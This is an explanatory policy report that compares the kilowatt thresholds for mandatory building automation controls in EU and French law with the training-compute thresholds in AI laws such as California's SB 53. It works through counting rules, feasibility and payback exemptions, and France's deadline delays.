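# Size and capability thresholds that trigger mandatory controls: building law and AI regulation

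## What a threshold mandate is and why building law is a useful comparison

A threshold mandate is a legal duty that applies only to things or firms above a stated value of some measure. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1275* (2024) requires EU countries to mandate automatic monitoring and control equipment, wherever feasible, in non-residential buildings whose heating can deliver more than 290 kilowatts. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report serious safety incidents to the state. In each case one number determines whether the law requires monitoring, so an office block at 280 kilowatts is exempt for now, as is a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations.

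The building rule is a useful comparison because it is simpler and more developed. Its threshold is a plain engineering quantity, and its text already sets the date, 31 December 2029, by which that threshold falls to 70 kilowatts. Compute thresholds in AI law are recent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, traces the first one in force to a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 operations. SB 53 came in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI.

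### Kilowatts, training compute and FLOP

A kilowatt is 1,000 joules of energy per second. An electric kettle draws 2 or 3 kilowatts, so a 290-kilowatt heating system can produce as much heat as a hundred or more kettles running at once. The directive's threshold applies to effective rated output, the maximum power the manufacturer guarantees the system can deliver continuously, regardless of how much the system runs. A 300-kilowatt boiler is over the 290-kilowatt threshold even if it runs only two weeks a year.

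Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one such operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has traveled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip for AI work that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would keep about 10,000 of these chips busy for a year, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at full speed.

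The kilowatt figure measures a rate, like speed, while the FLOP figure measures a total, like distance. A heating system's kilowatt figure is known from the day it is installed, but a model's FLOP count rises during training and can rise again with later training. SB 53 deals with this by also covering a developer that has begun a training run and intends to pass 10^26 FLOP.

### The parts of a threshold mandate

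Both laws come apart into the same pieces.

- The trigger metric is the quantity the law measures to decide whom it covers. In the directive this is effective rated output, in kilowatts.
- The level is the value at which the duty begins, such as "over 290 kW".
- The counting rule settles what goes into the total. For inspections, the directive adds up all the heat and cooling generators in a system, so two 40-kilowatt boilers feeding one system count as 80.
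- The duty is what the owner or developer must do once over the level. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it.
- The start date fixes when the duty begins to bind. Buildings over 290 kilowatts had until 31 December 2024, and those over 70 have five years more.
- An exemption releases some of those above the level. The directive asks for controls only "where technically and economically feasible", which is a feasibility exemption.
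- Inspection and penalty give the duty its force. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53.
- The revision clause says who may reconsider the definitions, and when. SB 53 orders the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The rule for what to count can matter as much as the level of the threshold, though the level gets most of the attention. Suppose a developer spends 9.5 × 10^25 operations on a model's pretraining (the large first training run) and another 0.8 × 10^25 on fine-tuning it for particular tasks. SB 53 counts both, so the model exceeds its threshold of 10^26. The model would fall below that threshold if only pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler propose. They would exclude fine-tuning partly because many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly and nobody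 could keep re-measuring it.

### Why laws use proxies, and how proxies go wrong

The directive is meant to reduce wasted energy. SB 53 is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Inspectors can't measure such a risk in advance, so legislators write the rule around a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the waste or the risk. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some driving above 55 miles an hour is safe and some below it is dangerous.

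Training compute has a similar appeal. Heim and Koessler argue that it rises with a model's capabilities and is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can check it from outside. It also reflects a developer's spending. In a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the bill's author defends the 10^26 threshold by arguing that companies at that scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so the law reaches only firms that can afford to comply.

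A proxy can cover harmless cases, which makes the rule over-inclusive, or miss harmful ones, which makes it under-inclusive. Winter and Bullock give an example of each. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built a system whose missiles entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid.

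An example with ten invented buildings shows both errors. In the example, an engineer has visited each building and knows whether automatic controls would save a lot of energy there.

| Building | Rated output (kW) | Large waste? | Result at 290 kW | Result at 70 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 900 | yes | caught | caught |
| Office tower | 600 | yes | caught | caught |
| New laboratory | 450 | no | needless duty | needless duty |
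| Secondary school | 320 | yes | caught | caught |
| Hotel | 250 | yes | missed | caught |
| Supermarket | 180 | no | rightly free | needless duty |
| Swimming pool | 150 | yes | missed | caught |
| Small office | 110 | no | rightly free | needless duty |
| Library | 80 | no | rightly free | needless duty |
| Restaurant | 50 | yes | missed | missed |

With a threshold of 290 kilowatts, the law burdens one harmless building and misses three wasteful ones. With a threshold of 70, it misses only the restaurant but burdens four harmless buildings. No threshold removes both errors, because any threshold low enough to cover the school also covers the laboratory, which has a larger heating plant but isn't wasteful.

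Whether lowering the level is worth it depends on what each error costs. Let *h* be the cost of one needless installation and *m* the cost of missing one wasteful building. The errors then cost *h* + 3*m* at 290 kilowatts and 4*h* + *m* at 70, so the lower level is cheaper when *m* is more than one and a half times *h*. A legislator who estimated *m* from hospitals and office towers would overstate the benefit of the lower level, because a small wasteful building has less to waste. A feasibility exemption reduces the cost of the lower level. If the library's owner can show that controls would cost more than they save, the lower level leads to three needless installations instead of four.

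AI compute thresholds involve the same trade-off. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold may cover harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones. They also note that the risk associated with a given amount of training compute is highly uncertain. Nobody can yet fill in the third column of the table for AI models with much confidence.

### A duty to look and a duty to act

The burden of a needless duty depends heavily on what the duty is. Some thresholds trigger a duty to look, by reporting, testing or letting an inspector in. Others trigger a duty to act, by installing controls, changing the product or stopping. The EU directive has both. Heating and air-conditioning systems above 70 kilowatts need regular inspections, each ending in a report with recommendations. Non-residential buildings with systems above 290 kilowatts need control equipment that continuously monitors, logs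 and analyses energy use and allows for adjusting it.

SB 53 mostly requires reporting. Developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of incidents. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. This requires them to act as well as report, though each developer largely decides what its framework commits it to.

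This distinction matters a great deal to Heim and Koessler. They want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter to identify models that warrant notification, testing and risk assessment, and then to choose safeguards based on the results. But they accept that regulators may tie precautionary safeguards directly to compute, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also treat the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

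The arithmetic above partly supports them. Filing a report burdens the developer of a harmless model far less than halting a product would, so *h* is small, and a regulator can accept a crude metric and a low level. But a missed report matters only if somebody would have read it and had the power to act on it. Where nobody does, *m* is close to zero as well.

### Where the comparison breaks down

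A boiler has a fixed output, which the manufacturer prints on a plate, and an owner who wants a different output has to buy different equipment. An AI model's danger, however, can change even though its training compute stays the same.

Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or better instructions, or by fine-tuning it at a small fraction of the original training cost. Pistillo and colleagues cite gains from such improvements equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. A model can also spend more computation on each answer, by reasoning at length or by producing many attempts and keeping the best. Computation at the time of use is called inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that more of it can alter a model's risk with no additional training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as a possibility rather than a measured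 result, that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses heavy inference. If this is roughly right, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute specified in California's threshold could have the capability the threshold is meant to catch. *Beyond Training* also compares the existing compute-threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

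An entry in the table's "large waste?" column can change after the law has applied the threshold. A building may waste more energy if a new tenant keeps longer hours, but a 50-kilowatt heating system cannot waste much more than 50 kilowatts however badly its owner runs it, so its rated output limits how much waste the law can miss. Training compute does not limit harm in this way, because it is the same whether one laboratory or a hundred million people use the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues against using training compute alone, partly because it does not measure how models spread through the economy.

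The AI threshold also becomes outdated in a way the building threshold does not, since a kilowatt of heat will be the same in 2029 as in 2024. Winter and Bullock cite a simple image-recognition model that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a given compute threshold, including some whose models are harmless. As training methods improve, models below the threshold become more capable. Winter and Bullock expect any compute threshold to soon become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

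Finally, a model's training compute can be hard to establish. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring it, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies may not disclose the exact figure or even track it. Heim and Koessler did not regard the exact counting method as critical, because the compute behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. That is a fair answer for a model far above or below the threshold, but a weaker one for a model whose developer planned the training run to finish just short of it.

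## How EU law makes building controls mandatory: from 290 kW to 70 kW

The EU's control requirement for buildings grew out of dissatisfaction with inspections. The Energy Performance of Buildings Directive of 2010 (Directive 2010/31) required EU countries to arrange regular inspections of boilers and air-conditioning systems. By 2016 the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, thought these inspections achieved too little. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) mentions cheap improvements, such as balancing the flow of water through a heating system or fitting thermostatic valves, that still got too little attention despite very short payback periods. The Commission argued that electronic monitoring had proved an effective replacement for inspections, notably in large installations.

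A directive binds governments, so building owners must comply only once their country has written it into national law, a step called transposition. National rules may be stricter than the directive but not weaker.

### The 2018 amendment

The Commission had proposed letting countries choose controls in place of inspections. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, made controls compulsory when they amended the directive in May 2018. One reason given at the start of the amendment is that heating and cooling account for almost half of the EU's final energy consumption (European Union, 2018).

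Article 14 of the amended directive covered heating, and Article 15 set parallel rules for cooling. Under Article 15, countries had to set up regular inspections of air-conditioning systems over 70 kilowatts. They also had to require controls by 2025, where technically and economically feasible, in non-residential buildings with systems over 290 kilowatts. A building with the required controls no longer needed inspections.

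The rules sorted non-residential buildings into three bands. Those below 70 kilowatts needed neither inspections nor controls. Those between 70 and 290 needed periodic inspections, and those above 290 had to install controls, which exempted them from inspections. The exemption saves little compared with what the controls cost. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2016) puts the average cost of an inspection at €200 and the typical cost of controls at €30 per square meter, or €60,000 for an office of 2,000 square meters.

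Countries had until 10 March 2020 to transpose the amendment. The phrase "by 2025" left some doubt about whether the deadline fell at the start or the end of that year, until the 2024 directive specified 31 December 2024.

### What the 2024 recast requires

The 2024 directive is a recast, a new text that replaces the old directive and all its amendments. It entered into force on 28 May 2024, and countries had until 29 May 2026 to write it into national law, according to the European Commission's *Commission sets EU's building sector pathway towards greater energy efficiency and decarbonisation* (2025). Article 13 keeps the 290-kilowatt threshold for controls and adds a second at 70 kilowatts. Both thresholds also apply to lighting and inspections.

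| Duty | Over 290 kW | Over 70 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Building automation and control system | by 31 December 2024 | by 31 December 2029 |
| Automatic lighting controls | by 31 December 2027 | by 31 December 2029 |
| Inspection, unless an exemption applies | at least every 3 years | at least every 5 years |
| Smart readiness rating | Commission to adopt rules by 30 June 2027 | no duty |

The smart readiness rating in the last row scores a building's ability to adapt its operation to its occupants and to the electricity grid.

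A building automation and control system, or BACS, is the equipment, software and engineering that runs a building's technical systems automatically and helps people to run them by hand. The European Parliament and Council list four things it must be capable of:

- It must continuously monitor, log and analyze energy use, and allow for adjusting it.
- It must benchmark the building's efficiency, detect losses, and tell the person in charge of the facilities where there is room for improvement.
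- It must communicate with connected systems and appliances inside the building, including those of other manufacturers.
- From 29 May 2026 it must monitor indoor environmental quality, which covers conditions such as temperature, humidity, ventilation and contaminants.

The Commission's 2016 proposal called for systems capable of "adjusting" energy usage. The adopted wording of the first item, "allowing for adjusting", leaves room for a facilities manager to read the data and adjust the system by hand. The second item also relies on a person, since the alert goes to the building's own staff and not to a public authority. Because the list describes capabilities, Article 13 does not require a building to save any particular amount of energy, and an owner whose staff ignore every alert has still installed the required equipment.

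The fourth item also applies to buildings that already had controls. According to the European Commission's *Technical building systems, indoor environmental quality and inspections* (2025), guidance to help governments transpose the recast, a building over 290 kilowatts that met the 2024 deadline still had to add indoor monitoring by 29 May 2026. Without this monitoring, the building loses its exemption from inspections. Sensors in the ventilation system can meet the requirement if they exchange data with the main controls.

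For technical quality, the guidance refers to Class B of EN ISO 52120-1, a European standard that grades building controls by what they can do. Owners may leave out individual Class B functions that are not feasible in a particular project, but they must document why. The *Checklist of compliance of building automation with EPBD requirements* (2026) from CEN, a European standards body, gives owners a procedure for showing that a system complies.

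Whether a building needs lighting controls also depends on the output of its heating or cooling plant. The controls must divide the building into suitable zones and detect whether anyone is there. Heating output gives some indication of a building's size, but very little of how long its lights stay on in empty rooms.

The rule for homes has no kilowatt threshold. From 29 May 2026, new residential buildings and those undergoing major renovation must have electronic monitoring, effective controls and the ability to respond to outside signals, where feasible. Countries may exempt single-family houses under renovation if the costs exceed the benefits.

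### How to count the kilowatts

According to European Commission guidance, the controls duty applies if either heating or cooling capacity reaches the threshold by itself. A building with 200 kW of heating and 200 kW of cooling is therefore below the 290 kW threshold, even though the total is 400 kW. Several boilers that feed one heating system should still count together, as they do for inspections, because the directive defines a heating system as the combination of components that raises the indoor temperature.

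The Commission's guidance excludes from the threshold any system that serves something other than the building, such as hot water for an industrial process or refrigeration for a storage room. If one boiler serves both purposes, the owner may count only the part of its output that serves the building. In the Commission's example, a hotel boiler supplies the radiators, the guests' hot water and the industrial washing machines, and only the washing machines' share is excluded. The manufacturer's plate doesn't show that share, so someone has to estimate it.

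For inspections, by contrast, the owner adds heating and cooling output together. A heat pump used for both counts twice, once for each output, but one used only for heating counts once. Separate small systems are not added together, so four apartments that each have their own 20-kilowatt boiler and no air-conditioning do not count as one 80-kilowatt system. Once a system is over the threshold, the inspection covers all of it, including ventilation that runs independently of the heating.

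Three hypothetical buildings show how far the two counts can differ. The first is an office tower, and the second is a hotel whose boilers have a rated output of 320 kilowatts, including 50 that an engineer attributes to the laundry. The third is a clinic with a single heat pump that heats in winter and cools in summer.

| Building | Heating that counts (kW) | Cooling (kW) | Controls due | Lighting controls due | Total for inspections (kW) | Inspections if it has no controls |
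|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tower | 600 | 450 | end of 2024 | end of 2027 | 1,050 | every 3 years |
| Hotel | 270 | 200 | end of 2029 | end of 2029 | 470 | every 3 years |
| Clinic | 45 | 40 | no duty | no duty | 85 | every 5 years |

The hotel's boilers are rated at over 290 kilowatts, but excluding the laundry's share lowers the relevant figure to 270, which gives the owner five more years to comply. This depends on the engineer's estimate of the laundry's share. If it were only 25 kilowatts, the figure would be 295 and the owner would already have missed the deadline. The hotel must still be inspected as often as the office tower, because its cooling also counts for inspections.

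The clinic doesn't need controls, even after 2029, because neither 45 kW nor 40 kW is over 70 kW, but it does need an inspection every five years. If its owner stopped using the heat pump for cooling, the total would fall to 45 kW and the inspections would end.

### What "technically and economically feasible" means

The European Commission wants governments to read the feasibility exemption for controls narrowly. They should define the conditions in advance, publish them, and have public authorities supervise how owners use them, so that an owner or installer cannot declare a project infeasible on their own. They should not exempt whole categories of buildings, and even for a listed historical building, the decision has to rest on evidence about that building.

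Technical infeasibility means the features of the building or its systems make the requirement impossible to meet. An example in the guidance is a rule requiring pipe insulation when some of the pipes are inaccessible. A third ground, functional infeasibility, covers work that would greatly reduce the building's usable space or break a safety rule. It applies to residential buildings but not to the non-residential controls duty, so an office owner cannot rely on it.

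Economic feasibility is harder to define because the guidance offers more than one test. A government can compare the expected benefits with the costs over the life of the system. It can set a maximum payback period, which is the time the savings take to repay the investment. Or it can check whether the costs are out of proportion to the usual cost of such work.

Whether a building must have controls can depend on which test a country uses. Suppose controls for the hotel cost €60,000, save €9,000 a year and last 15 years. They would save €135,000 in total, more than twice their cost, so they pass the first test. They would take six years and eight months to pay back the investment, so the hotel would be exempt under a five-year payback limit but not under a ten-year one. The guidance cites France as having a ten-year test and Germany as having no feasibility condition above 290 kilowatts.

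The Commission's guidance is more specific for lighting controls than for heating and cooling controls, which cost much more. The Commission treats automatic lighting controls as generally feasible in new non-residential buildings. For existing ones, it uses an expenditure factor, which compares the efficiency of a lighting system with that of a reference system. Owners should treat the controls as feasible if the factor is 6 or more, and the Commission recommends a calculation if it is between 2 and 6.

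### Where the 290-kilowatt threshold came from

The European Commission's original proposal, in 2016, based the threshold on annual energy use rather than kilowatts. It applied to non-residential buildings that use more than 250 megawatt-hours of primary energy a year, which includes the energy lost in producing and delivering what the building uses. In its impact assessment, the Commission explained that it wanted a level at which controls would pay for themselves within three years, and that it considered a threshold based on energy use more proportionate because energy use is linked to the potential savings.

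The figure of 250 came from the United States. A footnote in the assessment cites a presentation by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government laboratory, on low-cost automation for small and medium-sized commercial buildings. According to the footnote, a building of 20,000 square feet (about 1,860 square meters) typically uses 234 megawatt-hours a year and can save enough to pay for a full control system in three years.

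That payback is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same assessment. At €30 per square meter, controls for this building would cost about €56,000, so a three-year payback would require savings of almost €19,000 a year. The assessment values energy at €1 billion per million tonnes of oil equivalent, or about 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the building's entire annual energy bill is about €20,000, and controls that cut it by a fifth would take nearly 14 years to pay for themselves. Electricity costs more than this average, but even at twice the price the payback would take about seven years. The three-year figure therefore seems to depend on much cheaper equipment than the Commission assumed elsewhere.

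Parliament and the Council then changed the trigger metric to effective rated output. An owner can usually read this off the equipment, while typical annual energy use requires a calculation or a meter and some agreement on what is typical. But rated output is less closely tied to savings. A 290-kilowatt heating system delivers about 250 megawatt-hours a year if it runs for the equivalent of 860 hours at full power, and twice that if it runs for 1,720 hours. A building that uses its system for the longer time has far more to gain from controls. The payback argument therefore supports exempting small buildings in general, but it doesn't justify 290 kilowatts in particular.

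The official estimate of costs and benefits was also made for the 250-megawatt-hour version. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, had asked for an estimate of compliance costs and specifically mentioned building automation (European Commission, 2016). The final assessment estimated that the measure would directly require €1 billion to €3 billion of investment a year and save 5 to 7 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2030 (58 to 81 terawatt-hours), worth €5 billion to €7 billion a year. These totals also include monitoring equipment in large apartment buildings and better documentation of newly installed systems.

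The same figures imply that the Commission's mandate would have reached roughly 1.5% to 4.5% of all floor area, homes included. At €30 per square meter, €10 billion to €30 billion over a decade would equip between 330 million and 1 billion square meters. The assessment assumes that new construction adds 1% a year, or 223 million square meters, which implies a total stock of about 22 billion square meters.

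eu.bac, the European trade association for building controls, estimated in its *Guidelines for the transposition of the new Energy Performance Buildings Directive (EU) 2018/844* (2019) that the 290-kilowatt duty would save up to 49.7 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year. This is seven to ten times the Commission's figure for a broader measure. The association had estimated a payback period of three to five years in its 2016 submission to the Commission, but shortened it to two to three years in the 2019 guide, although its cost estimate stayed at €30 per square meter.

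*The impact of BACS measures in the revised EPBD* (Alessandri, 2024) cites a study by the consultancy Waide that projects savings peaking at 450 terawatt-hours a year in 2035, with benefits worth nine times the investment. That projection also covers homes and assumes that governments transpose the rules ambitiously. All these numbers are forecasts, and the Commission's lower one is the safer guide to what legislators could reasonably expect, since eu.bac's members sell the equipment.

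### Why the threshold falls to 70 kilowatts

The recast had a much larger aim than the 2018 amendment. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) presents it as part of the "Fit for 55" package of climate laws and sets out the goal of a zero-emission building stock by 2050. Because that goal covers every building, requiring controls only in the largest heating plants contributes little to it.

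Seventy kilowatts was already the threshold for inspections, so governments did not have to introduce a third level. After 2029, most buildings that needed only inspections will also need controls. The exceptions are buildings like the clinic, which pass 70 kilowatts only when heating and cooling are counted together.

Whether 70 kilowatts would pass the Commission's old payback test is a separate question. A simple model shows what would have to change. Part of the cost of controls is fixed, such as designing and programming the system, and part grows with the size of the plant. Let *F* be the fixed cost, *c* the additional cost per kilowatt, *s* the yearly saving per kilowatt and *K* the plant's output. The payback period in years is then

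(*F* + *cK*) / (*sK*) = *F*/(*sK*) + *c*/*s*

The first term shrinks as *K* grows, so the controls pay for themselves sooner in larger buildings. If all costs grew in proportion to size, *F* would be zero, the payback period would be the same for every building, and a size threshold would have no economic justification.

If the payback limit is *T* years, the smallest plant that passes the test has a capacity of *K* = *F*/(*sT* − *c*). Suppose *K* is 290 kilowatts when *T* is three years, and the size-related cost alone takes one year to recover. For *K* to fall to 70 kilowatts, the fixed cost would have to drop by about three quarters. Doubling energy prices would lower *K* only to 116 kilowatts. Raising the payback limit to a little over nine years would also lower *K* to 70 kilowatts, with no change in costs or prices.

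That last figure is close to the ten-year test in France. A government can therefore defend the 70-kilowatt threshold without showing that controls have become much cheaper, if it is willing to make owners wait about three times as long to recover their costs. If fixed costs have not fallen, many owners just above 70 kilowatts will have a reasonable claim to the feasibility exemption in countries with short payback limits.

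### Inspection thresholds moved in both directions

The threshold for mandatory controls has only fallen, but the threshold for inspections rose first. The 2010 directive required inspections of heating systems with boilers over 20 kilowatts and air-conditioning systems over 12 kilowatts. The 2018 amendment, which also introduced mandatory controls, raised both thresholds to 70 kilowatts. EUbusiness described the change at the time as a simplification that set one threshold for all inspections.

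The official reasoning was that inspectors should concentrate on systems where a visit could be useful. Recital 35 of the amendment, which eu.bac reproduces in its guide, directs inspections toward central heating and air-conditioning systems and away from small equipment such as electric heaters and wood stoves. The Commission had wanted to narrow inspections further for non-residential buildings, limiting them to those that use more than 250 megawatt-hours of energy a year.

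The 2024 recast kept the inspection threshold at 70 kilowatts but in effect reversed part of the 2018 increase, because heating and cooling capacity are now added together. The Commission gives the example of a system with a 50-kilowatt boiler and 30 kilowatts of cooling. Under the 2010 directive, both parts needed inspections because they exceeded the thresholds of 20 kilowatts for heating and 12 for cooling. Under the 2018 amendment, neither did, because each was below 70. Under the recast, the combined capacity is 80 kilowatts, so the whole system needs an inspection every five years.

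## Compliance, exemptions and delay in national building rules

France lowered its threshold to 70 kilowatts in April 2023, a year before the EU adopted that level, and gave owners of existing buildings until January 2027. In December 2025 it extended that deadline by three years. Most owners had not installed controls when the latest industry count appeared in 2024. The French rules apparently set no penalty for missing a deadline.

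### The French decrees of 2020, 2023 and 2025

A decree of 20 July 2020 wrote the directive's 290-kilowatt threshold into French law. In October 2022 the government announced a plan to cut national energy use by 10% by 2024. Building controls were one of the plan's tools, according to the government's guide to the rules, *Mise en œuvre de systèmes d’automatisation et de contrôle (BACS)* (2026). A decree of 7 April 2023 then lowered the threshold to 70 kilowatts.

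The guide and Soler (2026), in *BACS Decree*, a consultancy's summary of the latest change, give the following timetable.

| Building | 2020 decree | April 2023 decree | December 2025 decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, over 290 kW | by 1 January 2025 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Existing, 70 to 290 kW | no duty | by 1 January 2027 | by 1 January 2030 |
| Existing, 70 to 290 kW, owner replaces the heating or cooling system | no duty | at replacement | unchanged |
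| New, over 290 kW | permit applications from July 2021 | unchanged | unchanged |
| New, 70 to 290 kW | no duty | permit applications from April 2024 | unchanged |

Only the second row changed in 2025. An owner who replaces a 150-kilowatt boiler in 2026 must still install controls at the same time, while a neighbor who keeps an old boiler running has until 2030. This difference gives owners a reason to put off replacing inefficient equipment. However, the rule on replacements also limits the effect of the delay. If heating systems last about 20 years, owners replace 5% of them each year, so about a third of the buildings in this band would come under the duty between April 2023 and the end of 2029 regardless of the general deadline.

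The main article of the housing ministry's draft decree, *Décret n° XX du XX modifiant les décrets relatifs aux systèmes d'automatisation*, changes a single word, replacing "2027" with "2030". The final version, Decree 2025-1343 of 26 December 2025, appeared in the Official Journal the next day, according to Tennaxia's *HSE and Energy Regulatory Watch for December 2025*.

The ministry said it was moving the date to 2030 to align the French decree with EU law. The French government's *Note de présentation*, which accompanied the draft, points out that the directive requires controls above 70 kilowatts only from 2030. But France was free to keep its stricter date, so alignment with EU law explains why the ministry chose 2030 once it had decided on a delay, but not why it wanted one.

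Politics probably explains more of the delay. The same decree postponed two other duties for existing buildings to 2030: insulating heating pipes and installing thermostats that control each room or zone separately. The thermostat rule applied to homes as well as workplaces, and it drew most of the public attention. Finance minister Roland Lescure announced its postponement on 4 December after opposition from politicians and local authorities, according to The Connexion's *Requirement to equip French homes with programmable thermostats postponed*. Bruno Retailleau, leader of the right-wing party Les Républicains, joked that inspectors would soon be checking the thickness of sweaters. Far-right politician Marine Le Pen called the cost an enormous burden for homeowners.

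According to The Connexion, many people also objected to the thermostat rule in the public consultation. The government had to consult three official councils on the draft, and one of them, the High Council for Energy, strongly opposed the delay for homes at the request of consumer associations. Ignes, a manufacturers' organization whose members had spent months building up stock, called the postponement a major environmental setback. These reactions hardly concerned office blocks and hotels, whose owners gained the same three years with much less public argument.

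Batinfo's *Beware of falsehoods regarding the obligation to install a thermostat* sets out the manufacturers' broader case against delay. They argue that households still without thermostats will buy them only as the deadline approaches, or after it, so postponing the deadline by three years would only delay those purchases by three years. They add that repeated changes make every later deadline less credible. The first claim depends on how many people act early. By the manufacturers' own estimate, the share of households with room-by-room control rose from 12% before the rule to about 50%, although The Connexion cites reports that 27 million homes still had no device.

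The point about credibility applies more directly to building controls. Owners who installed them in 2025 to meet the 2027 deadline now know they could legally have waited. Whether waiting would also have saved them money depends on how quickly the controls pay for themselves.

### How France counts the kilowatts

French rules differ from the Commission's guidance on which buildings are covered. *Décryptage du décret BACS*, by the French sustainable construction network Novabuild, works through several cases at the 290-kilowatt threshold.

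France, like the Commission's guidance, counts boilers that work together as one system. It treats a heat pump and a separate backup gas boiler as distinct systems and counts only the larger, so a 150-kilowatt heat pump with a 50-kilowatt boiler counts as 150 kilowatts. Heat pumps in the same building always count together, even when they run independently.

Novabuild's example of this last rule is an office building with ten independent heat pumps, each with 25 kilowatts of cooling capacity, and a 50-kilowatt unit that cools a server room. The total is 300 kilowatts, so the owner must install controls. Without the server room's unit, the total would be 250. That unit probably would not count under the Commission's guidance, which excludes systems that serve something other than the building itself.

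The guide combines the outputs of boilers only if they are connected and in the same room. Two 200-kilowatt boilers in separate plant rooms therefore seem to count as 200 kilowatts, not 400. A designer could use this to keep a building below the threshold, though a second plant room would often cost more than the controls.

The duty falls on whoever owns the heating or cooling system, who may be a tenant. In a building on a district heating network, it falls on the owner of the substation that transfers heat into the building. If the network operator owns the substation, the duty passes to the owner of the heating installation inside.

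### The payback exemption

France exempts a building if a study shows that controls would take more than ten years to pay for themselves. The 2020 decree set the limit at six years, and the 2023 decree raised it to ten, so fewer buildings qualify for the exemption.

| Yearly saving | Payback | Six-year limit | Ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,500 | 12 years | exempt | exempt |
| €3,750 | 8 years | exempt | must install |
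| €6,000 | 5 years | must install | must install |

France lowered the threshold to 70 kilowatts and narrowed the exemption in the same decree. Controls take longer to pay off in smaller buildings, so a six-year payback limit would have exempted many of the buildings that the lower threshold had just brought in.

The official guide prescribes the calculation:

payback = (*I* − *A*) / (yearly energy saved × price of energy)

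Here *I* is the cost of buying, installing and configuring the controls, and *A* is any subsidy. The owner must obtain at least two quotes covering only what the law requires and use the cheapest. The owner estimates the energy saved as 15% of the connected systems' average consumption over the past two years, or a different percentage if an energy audit supports it. The owner then rounds the result up to a whole number of years.

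Assuming a 15% saving, a building is exempt if the net cost of controls is more than one and a half times the yearly energy bill of the systems they would run. In the first row of the table, a saving of €2,500 corresponds to a bill of about €16,700. One and a half times that is €25,000, which is less than the net cost of €30,000, so the owner is exempt.

Small changes can remove the exemption, which requires a payback of more than 10 years. A subsidy of €6,000 would cut the payback to 9.6 years, which rounds up to 10. An audit that found savings of 20% would raise the yearly saving to €3,333 and cut the payback to nine years. But an owner who wants the exemption has no reason to pay for that audit and can rely on the 15% figure.

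The formula also leaves out maintenance. DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *GTB et décret BACS* (2026), a presentation by a regional office of the environment ministry, advises owners to consider maintenance and operating costs as well as the purchase price. It gives controls a conventional life of 15 years. Repaying a €30,000 loan over that period at 5% interest costs about €2,900 a year. A system at that price with a payback of exactly ten years saves €3,000 a year, so it barely covers its financing, and a maintenance contract of a few hundred euros turns it into a loss. Owners close to the limit therefore benefit from the three-year delay. An owner whose controls would pay off in five years loses about €3,100 a year in savings, after financing, by waiting.

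In existing buildings, the test also applies to each connected system individually. If linking the boilers and ventilation pays off within ten years but linking the lighting does not, the owner can leave the lighting out. New buildings can claim an exemption too, but if the controls as a whole pass the test, every technical system must be connected.

The number of buildings that can claim the exemption depends mainly on what controls cost. DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine puts this at €15 to €45 per square meter, depending on quality and site complexity. A building that uses 150 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, at 12 cents each, has an annual bill of €18 per square meter. It would be exempt if controls cost more than €27 per square meter, which is well within that range, so it would be exempt at the Commission's typical figure of €30.

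The industry expects far fewer exemptions. In its guide to the 2024 directive, eu.bac cites the Waide study for an average payback of less than three years, and argues that economic feasibility would be a concern only in exceptional circumstances. Controls would save €2.70 per square meter a year in the example building, so they would have to cost about €8 per square meter to pay back in three years. That is roughly half the bottom of DREAL's range. Owners who get quotes in that range will reach quite different conclusions from eu.bac about feasibility.

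### Germany's rule without an economic exemption

Germany, by contrast, included no economic exemption in Section 71a of its Buildings Energy Act, as eu.bac points out. The section requires controls in non-residential buildings above 290 kilowatts.

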